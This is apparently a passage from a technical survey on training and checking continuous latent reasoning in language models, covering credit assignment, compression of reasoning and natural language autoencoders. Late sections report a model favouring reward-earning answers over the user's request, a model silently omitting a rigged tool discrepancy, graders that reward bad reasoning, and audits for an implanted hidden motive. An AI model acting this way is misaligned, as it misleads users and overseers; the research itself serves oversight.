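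Much of RLTT's advantage over GRPO comes from reaching an answer in fewer tokens. On MATH-500, RLTT scored 78.4% and GRPO 42.4% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 89.8% and 80.8%. On GPQA, a four-option science test, RLTT scored 38.4% and GRPO 19.7%. GRPO's score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its responses ended before giving an answer. RLTT's 9-point lead on MATH-500 at the longest limit is better evidence of improved reasoning than the larger gaps at short limits.

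### Credit for every prefix

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, score a sequence of thoughts at every point where it could end. Their model samples each thought from a normal distribution and can stop after any of them. During training, it writes an answer from every prefix, meaning the thoughts so far, and each prefix receives the reward

R = (c + p) · exp(−0.03 · T)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the typical probability the model gives to the reference answer's tokens, and T is the number of thoughts. The last factor favours short sequences.

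The method, LTF, trains the model as a generative flow network, which learns to sample each sequence in proportion to its reward instead of always looking for the best one. If s is the probability of stopping at a prefix, the prefix has a "flow" of F = R / s. For a prefix i and a longer one j, the flows should satisfy

F_i · (density of the thoughts from i to j, including the choices not to stop) = F_j

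The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over all pairs of prefixes. Suppose the model has generated two thoughts and has two candidates for the third. The first candidate gives a right answer with p = 0.8 and the second a wrong answer with p = 0.2, so their rewards are in the ratio 1.8 to 0.2. If the model is equally likely to stop after either, the balance makes the first candidate nine times as probable as the second.

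A thought that prepares a later calculation may receive little reward if the model stops there. It can still have the same flow as a thought with a higher reward, because a reward of 0.1 with a 5% chance of stopping gives the same flow as a reward of 1 with a 50% chance.

On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, LTF averaged 37.1% over five runs, using about three thoughts per problem. The best competing method scored 34.6%. However, CODI scored only 13.3% in this comparison, far below the 55.6% its developers reported. LTF's score is also only about four points higher than the one Chen and colleagues got when a model of the same size answered directly.

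GRPO with the same reward reached 25.9%, but that run lacked LTF's training on reference answers and its early guidance from written solutions. A closer test kept those parts and applied the balance only to complete sequences, which gave 35.8%. Applying it to every pair of prefixes gave 36.6%, and giving more weight to stretches where the model's choices were more varied gave 37.1%. Assigning credit to prefixes therefore added about one percentage point. Accuracy without the guidance from written solutions was 37.2%, so that guidance was not essential on this test.

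### Two thoughts with the same success rate

The three methods attach credit to different things.

| Method | What receives credit | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| LTC | The whole thought before an answer | Average reward of several answers written from it |
| RLTT | Every loop behind every written token | One advantage, shared by all loops in the attempt |
| LTF | Each prefix of a sequence of thoughts | Reward for stopping there and answering, reduced for length |

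If a model produces five vectors and makes an arithmetic error in the third, LTC lowers the credit of all five. LTF's reward may drop at the third vector. But none of these scores depends on how a thought leads to the answer. If the false doubling rule and the valid derivation from the circle problem led to 16 equally often, LTC would not systematically score either one higher. LTF would give the false rule a higher reward if it took fewer vectors, about 9% higher with two vectors instead of five and equally good answers.

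A rise in reward doesn't even establish that the answer depends on the thoughts. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to play chess with four continuous thoughts in place of part of its written analysis. GRPO then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% on 100 positions. In a separate run of the trained model, 58% of moves were legal with its own thoughts, 58% with one fixed vector in place of every thought, and 60% with random noise. A test on ten times as many positions also found no significant effect from either replacement. The model's moves hadn't depended on the content of its thoughts before reinforcement learning either, so the reward improved the moves without creating that dependence.

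Yang and colleagues report the opposite for Switch, whose thoughts had a problem-specific causal effect on the answer. GRPO's updates passed through the thoughts in Switch but not in the chess model, which may explain part of the difference. For both models, researchers had to intervene on the thoughts to find out whether the model used them, because the reward did not show this.

A similar comparison can also form part of the training signal. In SUBLAT, a method from Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance*, the model swaps each thought for one from another question at the same step. The credit depends on how much the swap changes the average log-probability of the right answer's tokens:

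Δ = log-probability with the model's own thought − log-probability with the replacement

If the typical probability of those tokens is 0.6 with the model's own thought and 0.5 with the replacement, Δ is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. If the thoughts don't affect the model's predictions, Δ is zero.

SUBLAT scored 34.1% on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, while CODI, which only imitates written solutions, scored 50.1% in the same comparison. SUBLAT's credit assignment also wouldn't show that the doubling rule is false, because replacing that thought with one from an unrelated problem would make the answer 16 less probable.

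## What can be checked when a plan is compressed?

Coconut can spend two vectors on one line of arithmetic. Compression works in the other direction: one vector or code replaces a longer span of reasoning, and the model has to generate everything that follows without the original words. If the span was x_1 to x_N, a compressor computes z from those tokens, and the model then predicts

p(next token | question, earlier text, z)

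Developers compress a plan into a vector or code to save tokens. This leaves a gap in the reasoning, so anyone checking the solution has to work from the vector or code, the surrounding text and the result.

### One vector for up to five tokens

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, compress only the spans that their system can predict reliably. Their method, SLT, repeats four steps during the reasoning:

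1. A small draft network predicts up to five upcoming tokens.
2. A gate gives each drafted token a confidence score and accepts tokens from the start of the draft until one falls below a threshold.
3. A compressor turns the accepted tokens into one vector, which the language model takes as its next input.
4. If the gate accepts nothing, the language model writes the next token as usual.

Suppose the draft is "so he needs 6 ×" and the gate assigns low confidence to the 6. SLT replaces "so he needs" with a vector, and the model writes the number itself. The model always writes out the final answer.

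The researchers first trained the compressor by replacing spans of written solutions with vectors and having the model predict the text that followed. They then trained the gate to accept a drafted token if the draft network and the language model each ranked the other's first choice among their top three. The gate therefore learns to predict whether the model would have written something similar, not whether the drafted content is true. Finally, they used GRPO, giving wrong answers zero reward and right answers a reward that fell with each written token.

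The choice of which spans to compress strongly affects accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from a variant in which a vector can stand for two or three tokens. The same trained model solved 35.2% of GSM8K problems when it compressed spans at random, with an average reasoning length of 14.3, and 50.6% when a learned gate chose the spans, with an average length of 11.9. Writing everything out gave 52.7% and an average length of 23.8.

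### Codes mixed with text

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SynLat*, use a finite codebook. They prepare the training data as follows:

1. A parser divides each written solution into short units, such as phrases and formulas, with an average length of 3.6 tokens.
2. A large language model that knows the right answer picks out the units that the remaining text makes easiest to recover. The developer decides whether to replace 25%, 50% or 75% of the units.
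3. Another network turns each of these units into a vector, and the nearest entry in the codebook supplies its code.

A smaller model then learns to generate the mixture of text and codes from the question alone. For the face-mask problem, it might produce "3 × 2 = 6", then code 417, then "6 × 2 = 12". Code 417 replaces the words "masks a day, so in two days".

A developer can look up which phrases have code 417 in the training data. But the smaller model learns its own embedding for each code and doesn't receive the codebook's vectors, so it may use the code differently than those phrases suggest.

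SynLat lost less accuracy than TokenSkip, which deletes tokens without replacing them. At the highest compression level, Qwen3-8B averaged 69.3% with SynLat and 61.1% with TokenSkip. But the two methods remove different parts of the text, so this doesn't show how much SynLat's codes contribute. Deleting exactly the units that SynLat replaces would be a better test.

### Vectors first, then a written solution

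*LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the written reasoning and adds an unwritten phase before it. Qwen3-14B first produces a few dozen vectors, feeding each one back as its next input, and then writes a solution while still attending to them.

A stronger model prepared the training data by summarising the idea behind each solution in a few sentences and then writing a shortened solution. The researchers allowed about one vector for every two tokens of the summary, or 41 vectors on average. They trained the vectors only to help the model predict the written solution, match the predictions of a copy that had read the summary, and stop at the right point, not to reproduce the summary itself.

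LaTER raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 80.0% and used 33% fewer tokens. A control model trained on the same shortened solutions, but without the vectors, reached 73.3%, so the vectors account for a gain of two problems out of the competition's 30. The table uses this control as the written baseline for LaTER.

| System and test | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy with written reasoning | Accuracy with compression |
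|---|---|---|---|
| SLT, Llama 3.2 1B, four arithmetic tests | 58% | 56.9% | 54.1% |
| SLT, Qwen3-4B, same tests | 53% | 79.2% | 72.7% |
| SynLat, Qwen3-8B, five tests, low compression | 23% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| SynLat, medium compression | 44% | 77.9% | 73.2% |
| SynLat, high compression | 65% | 77.9% | 69.3% |
| LaTER, Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 17% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| LaTER, Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 16% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

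Accuracy fell more in some cases than the averages show. SLT lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5% to 46.5%, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, from 50.2% to 35.1%.

### How much can a code carry?

A choice among K options carries at most log₂ K bits. A 20-token step from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can therefore carry up to 20 × log₂ 50,000, or about 312 bits, while one code from a codebook of 512 entries carries at most 9. If a decoder turns that code into a full sentence, any information beyond those 9 bits must come from the context or from what the decoder has learned about such sentences.

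Real sentences carry much less information than the maximum because many of their tokens are predictable. Nine bits spread over 20 tokens is 0.45 bits per token, which is enough, on average, to specify each token if the context makes the correct one about 73% probable.

Compression is riskier for arithmetic. Two numbers from 1 to 99 and one of four operations give 39,204 possible expressions, so each of the 512 codes would have to cover 77 of them on average. A decoder given a question containing 6 and 7 could still turn a code for multiplication into "6 × 7 = 42". But if the model's original step was "6 × 7 = 48", a codebook based on similarity might well give it the same code. The decoder would then return the correct step, and a checker could not detect the error from the code.

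SynLat compresses much less than one code for 20 tokens would. Its average unit covers 3.6 tokens and carries at most 56 bits, and the large model is meant to leave the most important content as text. However, the large model learned from solutions with correct answers what to leave out of the text, so a mistake by the smaller model could fall inside a code.

The capacity of a continuous vector is larger and harder to bound. A vector of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits, but the network can't make use of differences too small to affect its output. If we treat this imprecision as random noise, the capacity is at most

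(d/2) · log₂(1 + S)

where d is the number of dimensions and S is the ratio of signal power to noise power in each. For d = 2,048, this gives 1,024 bits when signal and noise are equally strong, but only about 15 bits when the noise is 100 times stronger. The ratio would have to come from measurements on the particular model.

Training also may not store the right information in a vector, even when the vector has room for it. SLT compresses at most five tokens, which carry no more than 86 bits with a vocabulary of 150,000. Yet Xie and colleagues found that its compressor handled connecting phrases well and exact numbers poorly. Compressing random spans lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they kept every number as text, accuracy was 51.8%, but this also left about 80% of the original length instead of 30%.

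### Errors under extreme compression

In *OneLatent*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2026) compressed the whole chain of reasoning into one vector. They turned each written solution into an image and passed it through DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text in images. They trained their language model to match the resulting vector, then dropped this target and continued training on answers alone.

Average output, including the answer, fell from 74.6 tokens to 6.8, while average accuracy fell only from 54.9% to 52.7%. But accuracy fell sharply in arithmetic and rose in logic.

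| Test | No reasoning | Written reasoning | One vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 1.4% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| SVAMP | 5.0% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| ProntoQA | 91.0% | 94.5% | 99.8% |
| ProsQA | 60.4% | 76.2% | 97.8% |

A lack of storage is unlikely to explain the arithmetic errors. Any whole number below 10,000 fits in 14 bits, and the vector has 1,280 dimensions. The model probably had too little computation between the question and the answer. One vector adds only one pass through the network, and many of these problems need several calculations in sequence.

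The logic results are weak evidence that the vector contains a compressed argument. Hao's team had reached 95.5% on ProsQA without written steps or vectors. OneLatent's highest compression ratio, 87 to 1, comes from logic problems and is partly due to their wordy written solutions, which another language model had expanded to nearly 800 tokens.

In *RuPLaR*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compress less and tell the model which part of each step matters most. Each step becomes one vector, a weighted mixture of token embeddings. In the best version, the target gives 80% of the weight to the result and divides the rest among the other numbers and operators. For "6 × 7 = 42", 42 gets 80% and 6, × and 7 get about 7% each.

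With about three vectors per problem, Llama 3.2 1B solved 46.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 49.4% with written reasoning. Accuracy was 41.0% when the result had 70% of the weight and 39.3% when it had 30%. The drop from 46.0% to 41.0% is surprisingly large for a small change, so some of it may come from variation between training runs.

These mixtures are easier to check than most vectors because the model computes the weights itself. A program could read the weights directly and flag a vector that combines 6, × and 7 with a result of 48. It couldn't check the order of the numbers, because "10 − 4 = 6" and "4 − 10 = 6" have the same weights.

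### Checking the plan and its surroundings

Suppose a problem describes six rows of seven eggs, plus eight loose eggs. A vector replaces the step "6 × 7 = 42", and the model then writes "42 + 8 = 50". A developer could try to reconstruct the missing step, test whether the vector predicts the text after it, check that text, or check the final answer.

Reconstructing a step from its vector tests the vector's contents directly. Auxiliary decoders like the one in SIM-CoT do this during training, without seeing the question. A useful control gives the decoder a vector from another problem. If it still writes "6 × 7 = 42", it didn't need the original vector. Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the step is valid or that the model uses it.

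SLT offers a simpler option because the draft exists as text before the compressor receives it. A developer could save each accepted draft and grade it like any other written step. The saved drafts would show exactly what the compressor received, but not how much of it the vector retained.

Checks at the boundary of the span test whether the vector can adequately replace the text. SLT's compressor learns to make the vector predict the first token after the span. In the egg problem that token is 42, so the test is demanding. If the span had also covered "42 +", the next token would be 8, which the model could copy from the question even if the vector had lost the 42.

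Scoring a longer continuation is more reliable. To train the gate in their variant, Xie and colleagues tried writing one token (k = 1) or using a vector for two or three tokens at each boundary. They then measured how well the model predicted the rest of the reference solution and chose the k with the lowest total:

average prediction loss + λ · cost(k)

The penalties were 1, 0.5 and 0 for k = 1, 2 and 3, which favored longer compression. If the losses are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.60 and λ is 0.2, adding λ times the penalty to each loss gives totals of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.60. The gate learns to compress two tokens because that total is the lowest.

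This test worked only on problems that the model had not seen in training. On familiar problems, compression appeared to do almost no damage because the model had memorised the continuation. Any mistake in the reference solution also introduces error into the score.

The later text is easiest to check in LaTER, where the model still writes thousands of tokens on a hard problem. A person or a step critic can grade each line, and a complete, valid derivation supports the answer whatever the vectors contain. But grading the derivation doesn't test the plan, because the vectors might have encoded a bad plan that the model abandoned while writing, or a guess that it then found a way to justify. Li and colleagues call the written phase verification, but its training rewards predicting a good solution, not finding faults in the vectors.

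Carrying out a plan tests whether it works. A robot can attempt the planned movements, or a language model can generate rollouts from the compressed plan. As with other rollout labels, the success rate estimates the plan's value, not its validity, and depends on the system that carries out the plan.

A developer can also test whether a conclusion depends on the reason given for it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) presents a model that screens conversations against rules written by its user. The model uses four vectors to analyse what the person wants and six to find the relevant rules, then writes a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". If the developer deletes the only rule that the conversation violates, the verdict should change to safe. The verdict changed in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, an earlier screening model, and in 82% for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

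LPG was 72.2% accurate on a benchmark that included shuffled rule lists and lists with the violated rule removed. Written reasoning reached about 73.1%, and a version trained without vectors reached 68.1%. In a separate test, accuracy fell by almost 20 points when LPG was not trained to match a teacher's hidden states at the start of the verdict. The most important supervision therefore came just after the compressed reasoning. Deleting a rule can show that the verdict depends on it, but not that the vectors encode a correct interpretation of it.

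### Is one written solution the wrong target?

In *Beyond Imitation*, Zheng and Lee (2026) object to training continuous thoughts to imitate a single written solution. Suppose someone buys four pens at $3 each and four notebooks at $5 each. One solution calculates 4 × 3 = 12, 4 × 5 = 20 and 12 + 20 = 32. Another calculates 3 + 5 = 8 and 4 × 8 = 32. If the dataset contains only the first, imitation training penalises a model for planning the second. Zheng and Lee argue that this ties the model too closely to an arbitrary choice of solution and makes it worse on new problems.

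Their method, ATP-Latent, starts with imitation but leaves room for variation. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each thought and samples a vector from that normal distribution. An auxiliary decoder learns to write out each step from two such vectors. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

(1 + 0.1 · C) · correct + 0.5 · format

"Correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0. The coherence score C is the share of decoded steps whose result appears as an input to another step or in the final answer. If the pens-and-notebooks vectors decode to the three steps of the first solution, C is 1 and the reward is 1.6. If the second step decodes to "4 × 5 = 25" but the other steps and the answer stay the same, the 25 isn't used, so C is 2/3 and the reward is about 1.57. A correctly formatted wrong answer gets a reward of 0.5.

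GRPO can magnify the small coherence bonus. If four attempts are all correct, and two receive a reward of 1.6 while two receive 1.57, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, so coherence determines the whole update.

Steps can be coherent without being true. In the circle problem with five points, the doubling rule could decode to "1 × 2 = 2", "2 × 2 = 4", "4 × 2 = 8" and "8 × 2 = 16". Every result is used and the answer is right, so the false rule gets the full score of 1.6. The score is also valid only if the decoded text describes what the vectors do.

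Zheng and Lee also applied reinforcement learning to other methods, using Llama 3.2 1B and four arithmetic tests.

| Method | Average accuracy before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 41.7% | 45.5% |
| SIM-CoT, trained on top of Coconut | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| ATP-Latent | 45.8% | 47.7% |

Written reasoning scored 54.3%. ATP-Latent scored highest among the continuous methods, but by only 0.6 points. Plain Coconut gained the most from reinforcement learning. Rewarding coherence and format without checking the answers raised ATP-Latent's average from 45.8% to 46.7%. Before reinforcement learning, correct attempts tended to be more coherent than wrong ones, so coherence is some evidence of correctness.

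After reinforcement learning, ATP-Latent was more likely to find at least one right answer in up to 64 attempts, and in the printed examples its thoughts decoded to a wider range of solutions. This fits the argument against imitating one solution. But reinforcement learning also trains the model to produce correct answers, which could improve accuracy even if imitating one solution was adequate. Training one model on a single solution per problem and another on several would separate the two explanations.

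## Does translating hidden states into text restore step grading?

ATP-Latent's coherence score grades words that a decoder produces from the model's vectors. A more ambitious approach would translate every hidden state into text and give the text to an ordinary grader, as if the model had written out its reasoning. If the translation were accurate, the grader could again judge each step's validity as well as its value.

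### Grading Huginn's loops

In *LSRL*, Ren (2025) tried this with the looped model Huginn, using eight passes instead of the usual 32. Huginn's own output layers can predict a token from the state after any pass, so Ren didn't need a separate decoder. The method generates a passage of text, called a snapshot, from the state after each pass.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each snapshot for the quality of its reasoning and for progress towards a solution. LSRL rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 within a group of eight attempts and combined them with the result:

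snapshot score = 0.5 · quality + 0.5 · progress

process reward = Σ_k 0.99^(k−1) · (score of snapshot k)

total reward = 0.7 · (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) + 0.3 · process reward

Ren's formula can reward the process more than the outcome, although Ren describes its weights, 0.7 for the outcome and 0.3 for the process, as favouring the outcome. The formula adds up scores from eight snapshots, so the process reward can reach 7.7 and contribute 2.3 to the total, over three times as much as a right answer. A wrong answer whose snapshots all score 0.7 would earn 1.62, more than the 1.40 for a right answer whose snapshots all score 0.3. The outcome would dominate only if the code averaged the snapshots instead.

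GRPO then gives the whole attempt one advantage. LSRL therefore grades the passes separately but doesn't give them separate credit.

Ren trained on 500 GSM8K problems and adjusted only 0.17% of the model's parameters.

| Training | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8 | 13.49% | 5.61% | 24.07% |
| Reward for the answer only | 8 | 14.54% | 6.32% | 24.62% |
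| LSRL | 8 | 17.76% | 6.94% | 26.13% |
| No reinforcement learning | 32 | 24.87% | 11.24% | 27.97% |

Grading the snapshots accounted for about three-quarters of the gain on GSM8K. Still, LSRL closed only 38% of the gap between eight passes and 32 passes. With four passes, training raised GSM8K accuracy only from 8.36% to 8.59%. Ren suggests that the states after so few passes contain too little reasoning to grade.

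The gain may also come from a reward that varies more often between attempts. If Huginn solves 13.5% of problems, all eight attempts at a problem fail together at least 31% of the time. In those cases an answer-only reward provides no training signal, while the grader's scores still differ between attempts. Giving the same grader only the final text would show whether the earlier snapshots matter.

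Ren prints the snapshots for one problem. John cuts down 30 trees, gets 25 planks from each, and makes tables that take 15 planks and sell for $300. After paying $3,000 for labour, he has a profit of $12,000. The trained model's third snapshot has the correct count of 750 planks but applies the $300 price to each plank instead of each table, giving a profit of $222,000. By the eighth snapshot, the planks are grouped into 50 tables and the answer is correct.

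Ren also found stray text in the first snapshot ("first 300 seconds is not enough") and an irrelevant remark about an "astronomically large number" in the second. The grader scores a whole passage at once, so a short fault may barely lower the score. It also sometimes overrates arithmetic with mismatched units, such as the $300 planks, so the model can earn reward for bad reasoning. Ren warns the model could learn phrasing that scores well without reasoning any better.

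More fundamentally, the snapshots may not be translations of the states. One state directly yields a prediction for only one token, and writing a paragraph takes much more computation. A snapshot is probably closer to what Huginn would write if it stopped early than to a description of what it had computed by then. Training Huginn to write better snapshots could still be useful, much as RLTT improved Ouro by training its early loops to predict the final tokens.

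### Three claims about decoded text

Suppose a decoder turns a vector from the egg problem (six rows of seven, plus eight loose eggs) into "6 × 7 = 42". That text could support three claims, and each needs its own test.

- The text is fluent. A person can check this by reading it.
- The text matches information in the state. To test this, researchers can try to reconstruct the state from the text alone, using states held out from training. They can also swap in a state from another problem and see whether the text changes.
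- The model uses that information. To test this, researchers have to intervene on the state. If they change it to represent 48 instead of 42 and the answer changes from 50 to 56, the model used the number. If the answer stays at 50, the model may have calculated 42 again elsewhere.

If all three claims hold, grading the words also grades the model's step. They could all hold for a decoded "6 × 7 = 48", and the grader could then catch a real mistake. LSRL provides evidence only for fluency. SIM-CoT's decoder provides better evidence that the words match the hidden state, because it has to write each step from that step's vector, but it doesn't show that the model uses the step.

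### Rebuilding a state from its description

The most developed test of the match between text and state comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h (the vector at one layer and token) and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover h. Both learn to reduce

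loss = average of |h − reconstruction from z|²

The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It needs no labels for what an activation means, but the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude because the verbalizer otherwise produced nonsense.

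They measured success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. This share rose from 0.3–0.4 after the initial training to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the two copies probably weren't using a hidden code in the wording.

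However, the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source the passage didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were more accurate than claims about details. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

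Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests the wrong property. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, a verbalizer might write "6 × 7 = 48" for every state that represents 42, and the reconstructor trained with it could learn to map that equation to the correct state. Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal the problem, since a French translation would still contain 48.

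A separately trained reconstructor wouldn't have learned that convention. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with both a co-trained and an independent reconstructor, and uses mismatched activations to find the score expected by chance. It judges faithfulness one claim at a time, and explicitly doesn't use the term to mean that a description captures the model's later computation.

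Even when the reconstruction score isn't gamed, a description can score high and still contain an important mistake. Suppose the difference between 42 and 48 accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation. A description that gives the wrong number but gets everything else right could still score 0.99.

Other methods test the content of the text more directly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the passage behind an activation and have a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. Compared with the best earlier method, their method, AVPO, recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often and details up to 9.3 points more often. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed list of candidate concepts and swaps the model's state to check that the ranking of the concepts changes, which it would not if the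 decoder were guessing from the list alone.

### Do continuous thoughts drive the answer?

None of these tests shows that a model uses the information in its state. Replacing Coconut's thoughts with noise sharply reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, so the thoughts affect its answers, but this method can't show which information in them matters.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* compares Coconut and CODI with control models, all based on GPT-2. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but used fixed placeholder tokens instead of feeding its vectors back as inputs. Another was a Coconut model whose training jumped to a different stage of the schedule 30% of the time.

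The researchers passed each model's states through its output layer and counted how often the resulting tokens matched intermediate numbers in the written solution. The placeholder model produced more matches than CODI but answered far fewer problems correctly, which casts doubt on earlier work that took such matches as evidence that CODI uses its thoughts as a scratchpad. In every model, the order of the thoughts also matched the order of the written steps much less closely in later steps.

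The team then removed the thoughts.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K without thoughts | ProsQA | ProsQA without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Coconut with a disrupted schedule | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Placeholder model | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Removing thoughts raised one model's GSM8K accuracy by eight points. Training had kept returning that model to other stages, including ones with written steps, so it may have started writing out its reasoning again. Removal can therefore make a model switch methods, and its behavior after the switch is a poor guide to what it was doing before.

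Causal tracing leaves the thoughts in place. The researchers ran a model on one problem, then on another with a different answer. During the second run, they replaced the state at a chosen position with the one from the first run and measured how much this restored the original predictions:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original predictions after replacement / distance before replacement)

If replacement reduces the distance from 2.0 to 0.5, recovery is 0.75. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts recovered nothing, while restoring the question recovered most of the original predictions. On GSM8K, restoring single thoughts had small effects, but restoring all of them gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, CODI and the model with the disrupted schedule. That last model's thoughts strongly influenced its answers, even though it did better without them.

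Finally, the team looked for the directions in each thought that most affected the prediction loss. On GSM8K, removing these directions lowered accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removing them had no effect, but greatly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. The team concludes that the thoughts are used to varying degrees. Amplification is weaker evidence than removal because multiplying the chosen component by as much as 100, as the team did, can put the model in states it would never normally reach.

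### Evidence for a readable plan

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, they call continuous thoughts "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". Working with Coconut and CODI models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a linear map to turn these thoughts into the hidden states of a model that reads the written solution. The map raised the thoughts' cosine similarity to those states by 0.61 compared with leaving them unchanged.

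This shows that the thoughts contain information related to the written steps, but both sets of states also depend on the question. A map trained on the hidden state at the end of the question might do almost as well. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much information the thoughts add beyond the question.

Chang's team also intervened on the thoughts.

| Intervention | Answers that changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
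|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards a state that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought in the direction that favours the right answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use all the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

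The researchers take the edits as evidence that early thoughts are "causal hubs". Moving one thought towards the right answer multiplied that answer's probability by about 2.8. But this edit changed more than twice as many answers as removing every thought did, so it must have added an influence that the thoughts didn't have before. A vector can steer the answer even if the model wasn't using it to work the answer out.

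The transplant is a better test of whether the thoughts contain a plan for a particular problem. If they do, transplanting thoughts from another problem should often change the answer, as transplanting written reasoning did. But the transplanted thoughts changed only 2.5% of answers, fewer than removing the thoughts did. The model may have relied mostly on features that thoughts for different problems share.

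Chang and colleagues interpret the transplant differently, as the transfer of a reasoning plan. They report that 48.3% of the latent transplants had an effect in the donor problem's direction, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If the 48.3% is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, random changes would give about 50%.

Using the linear map to move thoughts towards the states predicted for written steps during normal use raised Coconut's GSM8K accuracy with Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 51.9%. Across all the models and mathematics tests, gains ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 points. These gains suggest the map captures something useful, but a general correction to badly placed vectors could have the same effect without a step-by-step plan.

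Both papers find that continuous thoughts can influence answers, but they disagree about whether readable content explains that influence. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* has the stronger argument because its controls produced the same readable patterns without the proposed mechanism. However, its interventions locate influential directions without identifying what those directions represent, so some thoughts may still hold the numbers a decoder finds.

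### Changing a state by editing its description

NLAs make a more specific test possible, because researchers can change one claim in a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente's team did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's state:

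new state = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

Here Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions and α sets the size of the change. When the change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers much more often than a random change of state did. The edit included no particular number, so this is good evidence that the model used information about the reward and that the NLA had described it correctly.

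Even this result supports only one part of one description. The experiments also used ordinary activations from models reading and writing text, and the NLAs were not trained on continuous thoughts. The same procedure could be applied to the egg problem by changing 42 to 48 in a decoded thought. If the model then answered 56, that would be direct evidence for the third claim.

### Reading a step closely enough to grade it

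NLAs have helped explain how a model reached an answer. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this, partly because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question. A grader who saw only the written response would have missed this step.

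Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an auditing test on a model with an implanted hidden motive. Automated auditors using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) found the motive 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools.

Finding a motive requires less accurate descriptions than grading mathematics does. A description can get several details wrong and still point an investigator to the right theme, especially if the theme recurs at many tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking the conclusions by other methods. But a step grader must distinguish "6 × 7 = 42" from "6 × 7 = 48", which have the same theme and differ only in a detail, and NLAs are least reliable on such details.

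*LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, so a developer could ask specifically which number the model had just calculated. But the question itself can make some answers plausible. When Fraser-Taliente's team trained similar decoders, rewording a question could shift scores by 10%, and the decoders sometimes confidently invented answers.

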